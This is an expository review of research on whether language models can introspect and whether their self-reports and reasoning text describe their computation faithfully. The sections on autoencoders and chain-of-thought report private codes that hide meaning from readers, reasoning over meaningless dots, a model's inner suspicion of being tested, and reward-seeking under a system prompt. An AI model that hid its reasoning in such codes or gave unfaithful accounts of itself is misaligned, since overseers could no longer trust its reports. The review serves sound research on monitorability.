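To find a vector for "bread", Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activation at one layer just before it responds. He subtracts the average activation for other words, which leaves a vector **v** that represents what is specific to bread.

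The model then receives a different prompt. It explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model's activations, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the response, Lindsey replaces each activation **h** at the chosen layer with

**h** + α**v**,

where α is the strength of the injection. In control runs he adds nothing. The prompt is the same in both cases, so only the activations can tell the model which kind of run it is in.

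A run counts as a success if the response is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition enforces internality, meaning that the model can't base its report on seeing the concept in its own output. In one response, the model denied detecting anything, called its state its "typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that the word was odd, which anyone reading the response could also have noticed.

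Of the Claude models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, correctly reporting the injected state in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 control runs. Among the other models, success was not closely related to general ability. Models that had only been pretrained often gave false alarms and did no better with an injection than without one.

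Opus 4.1 reported injections most reliably when they were made at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It usually failed to report weak injections, while very strong ones dominated its response. For example, when injected with "dust", the model wrote about seeing a speck of dust. Sometimes the model denied the injection while showing its influence, as when it wrote that it detected nothing and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

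An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by adding the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered unrelated questions to which it normally says no. The model did not say yes more often.

A positive report is therefore much better evidence than a denial. If researchers injected a concept in half of the runs, and a model detected 20 percent of the injections with no false alarms, all its positive reports would be right but 44 percent of its denials would be wrong.

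In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he also added a vector for that word to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. Adding the vector after the word had no such effect. The model's claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, even though Lindsey had written the word.

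### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The percentages for noticing and naming are shares of coherent responses, and the ranges show how much they varied across layers.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
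| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| False alarms in control runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 75% | 21% |

The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute the correct names to the injection itself, since adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has recognized anything.

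Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that a model's answers can carry some information about which concept was injected. They injected concepts into only an earlier part of the context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model detected 0.3 percent of the injections. This rose to 39.9 percent when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With this document in the prompt, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may have made the right word more probable without the model recognizing anything.

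Even the detection of injected thoughts may be less specific than it sounds. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen other questions during injections, at a layer and strength where its detection seemed genuine. In 29 percent of coherent responses, it reported feeling as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often than that.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two of the models that could tell injections from ordinary runs often reported an injection here too. When the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a third answer, the models still could not tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues infer that the models respond to anything irregular. The result shows that "somebody injected a thought"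 is a more specific claim than the models' evidence supports, but it does not show that the reports are independent of the planted state.

### From the injection to the answer

Several studies have examined how an injection leads to a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) identified what it calls gate features in Gemma 3 27B, which are normally active and push the model to answer "no". An injection activates many other features, which suppress the gates. When the researchers kept the injection but returned the gate features to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into a run with no injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25 percent of the time.

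Detection rates may be low partly because models tend to deny that they detect an injected state. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection in Gemma from 10.8 to 63.8 percent at a lower injection strength, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. In OLMo 3.1 32B, detection exceeded false alarms only after the model was trained on pairs of better and worse responses.

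In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task that did not require interpreting free-form answers. They added a concept vector at one of ten marked positions in a text, or at none, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own output as a clue. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position in 44 to 66 percent of injected runs on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the positions. The models correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of runs without an injection. These figures are favorable to the models because the researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best.

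They then identified two groups of attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism. "Gate heads" affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" help select which one. The researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model usually reported the position from the router heads' run. Few studies of any kind of explanation have traced the production link in such detail.

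But linking the injected state to the report may not require much. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. Early in training, the model answered at chance (11 percent), while a simple probe could identify the sentence from its activations 98 percent of the time. By the end of the first part of its training, before it had learned to act as an assistant, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers added the vector at a slightly later layer.

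The probe was right 37 percent of the time even in a network with random, untrained weights. A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network even if the network has not learned to monitor it, and a model only has to learn to read that trace. Rubin and colleagues note that success at this task therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has broader access to its own computation.

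### Ratings that depend on the wrong state

Researchers sometimes ask models to rate a state on a numerical scale, for example how happy they are. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with the outputs of probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They take no position on whether the models feel anything. They trained the probes on responses written in contrasting moods, such as happy and sad, and tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

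When researchers added a probe's direction to the activations, the corresponding rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings depend on these directions. But a rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the other three in only nine of the 32 combinations, and eight would be expected if the ratings didn't distinguish between the states at all. In a finer comparison, the ratings were slightly more closely associated with the right probe. Still, someone who reads a low happiness score can't tell whether it reflects low wellbeing or, say, low interest.

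Asking a model about its state also changes that state. Probe readings just after the question differed from those after an ordinary message by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last response had as large an effect. The model's ratings were only weakly related to the readings from before the question, which are the ones a researcher would want to know about.

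### Planted preferences

An injected concept plays no part in any decision, so reporting it is quite unlike explaining a choice. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came closer to an explanation by planting reasons for choices. They trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine, and the right choice was the option with the higher value of

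U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅,

where each x is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and each p is its weight. The training data contained the right choices but never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, which they had not trained it to do.

The model learned to choose according to the planted weights long before it could accurately report the weights it was using. Partway through training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted ones, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Because the planted weights were random, the model could not have stated them correctly by relying on common sense about washing machines.

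Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether the choices and the reports had a common cause. They trained 32 more pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter of the same character's preferences, and estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The contributions to the two tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, which suggests that the accurate reporters used more of the same components for both. But the researchers built all the accurate reporters on the later version of the original model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so other differences between the versions might explain some of the gap. The reports also describe general preferences, not the reasons for particular choices.

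### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Researchers usually haven't planted random weights in a model, so an accurate self-report may just be a good guess. Psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found this problem in people in 1977. The reasons people gave for their own behavior were often wrong and often matched what outsiders guessed from a description of the situation. People seemed to be applying common beliefs about why anyone would act that way.

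Researchers can make the same comparison with models by checking whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behavior than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. The advantage did not extend to complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

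Later comparisons have mostly found no such advantage. In *Strangers to Themselves (2026)*, models predicted their own behavior from a record of their past behavior. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for another model given the same records. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling (2026)* found that models were not consistently better at explaining their own behavior than each other's. According to *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, Song and colleagues found that models' stated judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

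Differences between the studies may explain the disagreement. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior and asked about short responses. They suggest that a model could answer such questions by working out its response internally and then reading off the property asked about, such as the second character. This would be a kind of privileged access, but it would let the model predict what it will say without knowing why.

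An outsider's ability to guess a model's self-report also doesn't show that the report didn't come from the process it describes. Anyone can guess how a model added 25 minutes to 10:40, but the model's account may still have come from the addition. A matching guess only removes one reason to think it did. Singh and colleagues found this weakness in experiments where models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only representations of the input words did about as well as the models, so the task did not require access to later activations.

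Concept injection avoids the problem in principle, because the prompt contains no clue to the injection. But the model's response may contain one, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection (2026)* points out that earlier injection studies did not test whether an independent observer could do as well as the model from the visible output.

### Planted states and ordinary states

A model that can report a state researchers have planted in it may still be unable to report the states it forms in ordinary use. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained models to report a single internal value, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. This is a simpler target than whole activations, which some researchers train models to put into words.

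After ordinary training, the reports correlated closely with the neuron's activity on new text. But when the researchers set the neuron to a different value, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the activity from other signals that usually accompany it, much as someone can estimate the temperature from the date. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. In Peirce's terms, the reports were accurate but were not indices of the neuron.

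When the training also included planted values, the models learned to report both planted and ordinary values. The two kinds still reached the report through overlapping but distinct sets of attention heads, so a test with planted values alone would not have shown that the route for ordinary values worked. Tang and colleagues accept a report as faithful introspection only if the model succeeds with both.

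Concept injection tests only states that researchers have planted. The injected vectors are strong and unrelated to the conversation, so a mechanism that responds to anything out of place could detect them. That mechanism would not help a model explain its ordinary reasoning, in which nothing is out of place. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was working normally when it added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. A model could detect every injected concept and still wrongly report that it did this sum by carrying the 1.

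## Can a text depend on an internal state and still describe it falsely?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 probably had no connection with the addition it described. A text can also depend closely on an internal state and still describe it wrongly, like a weathervane whose arrow is bolted on at a right angle. Much of the evidence for this failure comes from natural language autoencoders, which researchers train to write text that depends on a model's activations. The standard training does not directly reward true statements.

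### Turning an activation into text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only these passages and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers train both copies to bring the reconstruction **ĥ** as close as possible to the original activation **h**, and they measure success as

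variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²),

where **h̄** is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.3 and the constant guess has one of 1.0, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and they first train both copies on the resulting summaries. Later in training, they penalize the verbalizer for moving far from this style. The text therefore reads like an explanation mainly because the summaries did, and its fluency is no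 evidence that it describes the activation correctly.

### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Some experiments show that the verbalizer's words correspond to something in the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

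The added vector might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the edited text did not name the new output. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and added the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers more often. However, the original behavior was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld (2026) also point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this experiment connects the state with the choice but does not show that the state is a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward certain outputs, would respond to the added vector in the same way.

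Both edits run from the text to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the production link, which runs from the activation to the text, using a vector that represents awareness of being tested. Adding the vector to the model's activations made the verbalizer's texts mention testing more often, and subtracting it made them mention testing less often.

### Informative texts full of false claims

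The texts nevertheless contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. For the couplet, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often true than claims about details. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), therefore recommends reading the texts for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

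*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured both the information and the errors in texts from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Using only these texts, an AI judge picked the original passage's true continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time. Yet the passage contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the texts' claims.

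One example, from a Qwen model, shows how a text can be informative and false at once. The passage gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's text gives several incompatible names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both surnames are wrong, but they end in "-ell" like the real one, so some information about "Grizzell" probably reached the text.

Training for better reconstruction does not seem to remove such errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as training continued, even though deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose. A false detail can be useful to the reconstructor. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the passage concerns Korean history.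 Consistent with this, deleting false claims that were related to the passage did more harm than deleting unrelated ones.

Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reward. Their reward favors texts that narrow down the range of possible activations, not just texts that lead to one good guess. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84 percent under the usual reward to 72 percent for Qwen, and from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma.

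### An autoencoder that starts from false descriptions

An experiment from July 2026, which Lek and colleagues discuss, tested how much the truth of the initial summaries matters. The experimenters trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B in the normal way. For a second autoencoder, they told Claude to write initial summaries that were related to each passage but entirely false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that each autoencoder's verbalizer made about 1,000 new passages.

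| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, after training on summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained, at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims, after training on summaries | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims, at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although the judge found 99.3 percent of its claims implausible. The judge also found 92.4 percent of the normal autoencoder's claims implausible, so the difference between the two is smaller than the 99.3 percent figure alone suggests. Still, a good reconstruction score evidently gives little assurance that the claims are true.

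The experimenters said "implausible" instead of "false" because the judge compared the claims with the passage, not with the model's computation. If the model had represented a recipe as an advertisement, a claim about an advertisement would fit the activation but not the passage. Probably few of the errors are of this kind, but nobody has an independent record of what the activations represented.

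They suggest two reasons why false descriptions work so well. One is that the reconstructor may rely mostly on a few true fragments, in which case most of the false claims contribute nothing. Even when told to make everything false, Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each normal summary, which concerns that ending, reached 0.67. The other reason is that the false claims may vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, in which case they carry information about the activation even though their content is misleading. The experiment does not show how much each contributes.

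In a related test, the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but training on reconstruction eliminated it within 100 rounds. A sentence that never varies cannot help distinguish one activation from another, and it uses some of the limited space. Reconstruction therefore discourages text that is the same for every activation, but a false sentence that varies with the activation can survive.

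All these results come from one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters, using a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup for that model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made plausible claims much more often, even though it explained less of the variance (0.61).

### Which claims the reconstruction uses

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims individually by replacing each with a false alternative. Let r be a reconstruction score that is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. The importance of a claim is then

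r(original text) − r(text with that claim changed).

For a released Qwen autoencoder, r was 0.84, but only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims had an importance above 0.05. The true share is probably higher, since a control procedure detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. The score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the text but fell sharply when he masked its content words, so the general subject seems to matter far more than the specific facts. This test shows only which claims the reconstructor uses, and a claim could depend on the activation without the reconstructor using it.

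Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether true descriptions led to better reconstructions than false ones on a similar Qwen autoencoder, treating the verbalizer's own text as the true description. The true description led to the better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Against versions with a single false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it did so only 60 percent of the time. These comparisons covered just 35 conversations, so the result is compatible with the 50 percent expected by chance. False one-claim edits increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A user who chose between descriptions by reconstruction error would therefore often prefer a false one that kept most of the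 original wording to a true one that had been reworded.

Šekrst and Geld explain this by distinguishing the parts of a description that identify a state from the parts that describe what the state does. Suppose a text describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse. They say that the round trip at least establishes a causal chain from the activation to the sentence, but it does so only for the text as a whole. The clause about softening bad news might come entirely from patterns the verbalizer learned from the summaries.

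Dingeto also found false wording that the reconstructor did rely on. He built artificial stories and marketplace scenes from templates so that he would know every fact in them. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed what he calls private codes. For example, a verbalizer might write "Tuesday" whenever a merchant sells apples and "Friday" whenever she sells pears. The day would be wrong, but a reader who knew the code could infer the fruit. In one run, a code appeared in place of a fact that the model had not yet read, so the wording could have been true only by luck. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the coded words, which suggests that the codes were specific to the original pair. Denamganaï looked for private conventions in the released Qwen autoencoder and found little sign of them in its choice of words.

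### When the model reads its own text

A private code can develop because the writer and the reader of the text learn together. A model that writes a chain of thought also reads it, so it too could give words meanings that differ from their ordinary ones. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea to support its proposal to treat reasoning text as an externalized computational state.

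They compare the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, she can read the board and add one word. She would write down what she needs next, leave out most of the work she did in her head, and perhaps use abbreviations that only she understands. The model's activations do not give it a separate memory, because it could recompute all of them from the text.

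Their main example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42, and it needs the earlier numbers to calculate the last. But a reader can't tell from the list how the program calculated any of them, so text can be essential to an answer without explaining it. Another program might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and reach the same answer. This text has both the production link (each written number depends exactly on the number it stands for) and the use link (the answer depends on the written numbers), but it is inaccurate, because a reader who reads it literally gets every number wrong.

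The example shows that such a code is possible, but it does not show that language models use one in ordinary reasoning. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human language may make models more likely to store information in words with their usual meaning. Their unqualified claim that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation is too strong. For instance, the evidence suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated the square root of 0.64 in much the way its reasoning text described.

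### Irrelevant steps and rows of dots

Researchers can also train models to write text that helps even though its meaning is unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models from scratch on problems, a formal solver's intermediate steps, and the solutions. Other models, trained on corrupted steps unrelated to the problem, performed about as well. Models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution, and further training with reinforcement learning made their solutions more accurate without making their steps more valid.

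The corrupted steps were about something else, so their meaning cannot have helped. They may have let the models do more computation or made useful associations more likely. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares reasoning text to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. But his group's experiment shows only that models can learn to work this way when the training data allow little else. Large language models learn from text whose steps usually do bear on the conclusion. The researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further and said that his company's model reasons "like a human would".

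In an even simpler case, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that a string of dots can sometimes replace a readable chain of thought, as Quanta Magazine recounts. Models at that time generally needed special training to benefit from dots. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) now reports that frontier-scale models can carry out several steps of reasoning over dots or a meaningless count such as "1 2 3 4 5". The researchers recovered intermediate values of the calculation from the activations at these positions and found that the positions affect the answer.

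The activations at the dots hold these values, because they depend on the question as well as the dots. The dots themselves do not hold them, unlike the numbers in the program that adds 10. In Peirce's terms, the activations rather than the dots are indices of the calculation.

### Testing each claim separately

A causal connection between a text and an internal state therefore does not justify believing everything in the text. Researchers have to test each claim by changing the fact it describes, keeping other things as constant as possible, and checking whether the claim changes to match. If a verbalizer's text says that a conversation concerns trademarks, they could change the subject to copyright and check whether the new text says "copyright". If it still says "trademarks", the claim did not respond to the change. If it says "patents", the claim responded but is false. A claim should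 also stay the same when only other facts change. Models' ratings of their own states often fail this condition, as when a happiness score responds to the state that researchers call interest.

Such tests are easiest for claims about the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalized false ones in the last 50 rounds of training, and the checkable claims became much more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague. They also tested a causal claim by asking an AI judge to decide from the verbalizer's text whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They determined the correct verdict by removing the hint and checking whether the answer changed. Performance on this test improved early in training, then plateaued. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this may be because activations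 contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Claims about what a model believes are harder to test, because researchers may not be able to change the belief alone. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 did not mention suspecting that the scenario was artificial, but the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such texts became less common when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic. One would expect this if the texts reflected a belief about being tested, but Šekrst and Geld note that a state that merely registers artificial wording would respond in the same way. They propose editing only the clause that describes what the state does, using the reconstructor to turn the edit into a vector, and checking whether adding that vector changes the model's behavior as expected from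 the edited clause. If the edit leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the clause remains unverified.

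## How can the tests themselves be checked?

To check a faithfulness test, researchers need explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful, but nobody knows which of a model's ordinary explanations are faithful. *SIFT* (2026) describes two substitutes. Researchers can construct cases, for example by planting a decisive cue that the explanation does not mention, or ask experts to judge existing explanations.

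### Consistency is not faithfulness

Even without known cases, researchers can compare tests with one another. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) ran eight existing tests on 11 models and found that the tests disagreed widely. When Llama 2 7B judged whether one sentence follows from another, between 1 and 65 percent of its explanations passed, depending on the test. The much weaker GPT-2 hardly reacted to edits, so it scored 100 percent on tests that require a model to keep its answer, such as rewording, and 0 percent on tests that require it to change its answer, such as truncation.

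They conclude that these tests measure self-consistency. The tests change a model's input and check whether its outputs remain consistent, without examining how the model produces them. A model could be perfectly consistent even if it used one set of weights to answer and another to write explanations. They therefore call self-consistency "necessary, but not sufficient" for faithfulness. But passing some of these tests does not seem necessary. A model that retrieves "Paris" and correctly reports having recalled it would give the same answer if someone replaced the report with dots, so its faithful explanation would fail that test.

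Parcalabescu and Frank also propose their own measure, CC-SHAP. It hides parts of the prompt to estimate how much each word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They say that it, too, measures only self-consistency, though it comes closer to the model's computation.

*Position* (2026) likewise treats several measures of faithfulness as forms of self-consistency, and suggests training models on them. If the tests all measured one property, training on one should improve results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Training on one text-editing test improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, when 72 would be expected by chance. Training on the unlearning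 test improved scores on other tests more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons. But when several text-editing scores rose together, it was usually because the reasoning fitted the final answer better, which is again a form of consistency.

### Planting a known reason

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) constructed pairs of explanations in which one should be faithful and the other not. They altered a fact in a model's knowledge in two different ways, so that, for example, Rihanna is a researcher in one version and a lawyer in the other. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. That explanation and "She is a lawyer" both support the answer no, so a test cannot find the faithful one by checking which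 of them fits the answer.

The causal diagnosticity of a test is

D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score) / (all pairs),

and guessing would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava compared seven metrics on four tasks. The table shows the results of the five that apply to chains of thought, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B. It leaves out a task about capital cities, where the alterations often failed.

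| Test | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Questions needing several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Dots in place of the text | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Rewording | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

No test was reliably better than guessing, and the tests did not do clearly better on larger Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The dots test did well with Qwen on fact-checking, but with Gemma it usually picked the wrong explanation.

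The other two metrics have only a few possible scores, so they often give both explanations the same one. The formula counts these ties as failures, so the metrics' near-zero results don't mean they are worse than guessing. On fact-checking with Qwen, ties lowered the dots test's result from 0.82, when it measured changes in probability, to 0.008, when it recorded only whether the answer changed.

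These results also do not show that text-editing tests fail to measure the use link. "She is a researcher" and "she is a lawyer" are equally good reasons to answer no, so a model might rely on either one to the same extent. A test that measured this reliance perfectly could still score 0.5.

In their main comparison, Zaman and Srivastava altered the model's knowledge by stating a new fact in the prompt, and they generated the explanations separately instead of taking them from the model. An explanation labeled faithful is therefore accurate only if the model used the new fact to answer. They checked this by testing whether the model predicted the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one, and in fact-checking it nearly always did. But a sentence that repeats the prompt is bound to be easier to predict, even if the model ignored the new fact when it answered. When they altered the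 model's weights instead, the scores were lower but the pattern across metrics was similar. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that such constructed labels are tied to particular tasks and may not generalize.

### A detector that compares two graphs

Other researchers train detectors to flag individual texts as unfaithful. One detector, from *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), is supposed to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal computation.

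For each sentence, the detector selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and a different choice would have changed what followed. It traces these tokens with attribution graphs, and a small neural network condenses the result into one vector per sentence. These vectors form the "internal" graph. For the "external" graph, which represents the text, the detector averages the model's activations over each sentence at a middle layer. In both graphs, an arrow connects each sentence to the next, and weighted arrows connect a sentence to later ones with similar vectors.

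The detector then looks for the matching of sentences that makes the two graphs most alike. Their distance is

min over π of Σ [α(A(i,j) − B(k,l))² + (1 − α)‖x(i) − y(k)‖²] π(i,k) π(j,l).

Here x(i) and y(k) are the vectors of sentence i in one graph and sentence k in the other, and A and B contain the arrow strengths. The matching π determines how much of sentence i is paired with sentence k, and α sets how much the arrows count relative to the vectors. Two identical graphs have a distance of zero, and the detector flags a text when the distance exceeds a threshold.

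On four sets of texts by Llama 3.1 8B, the detector agreed with the labels in 69 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 53 to 74 percent for an AI judge that read the text. But the "external" graph also consists of activations, so the detector doesn't check whether a sentence is true. The distance also isn't independent of the labels, because Shen and colleagues trained the networks to make it small for texts labeled faithful and large for texts labeled unfaithful. A large distance therefore means that the text resembles those labeled unfaithful, and how well it indicates unfaithfulness depends on how the labels were made.

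### Labels made by reading

The labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench*, an earlier project with some of the same authors (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Two experts read over 1,000 chains of thought together with the questions and answers, looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, one-sided justifications and unexplained reversals. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning can't be observed and that these signs are substitutes for it. The labels therefore record whether a text looks like genuine reasoning, and the detector is validated against that resemblance.

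One question was what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model writes that it comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it did not stand for anything. The experts labeled this unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". The model does not appear to have overturned anything, and even a real reversal would not show how it chose its answer. The experts justified another label by saying that the text "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

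The experts' final labels agreed closely (0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they had already discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Their agreement shows only that they applied the criteria in the same way. Parcalabescu and Frank had argued that people cannot label faithfulness at all, because nobody knows how billions of parameters interact to produce an answer.

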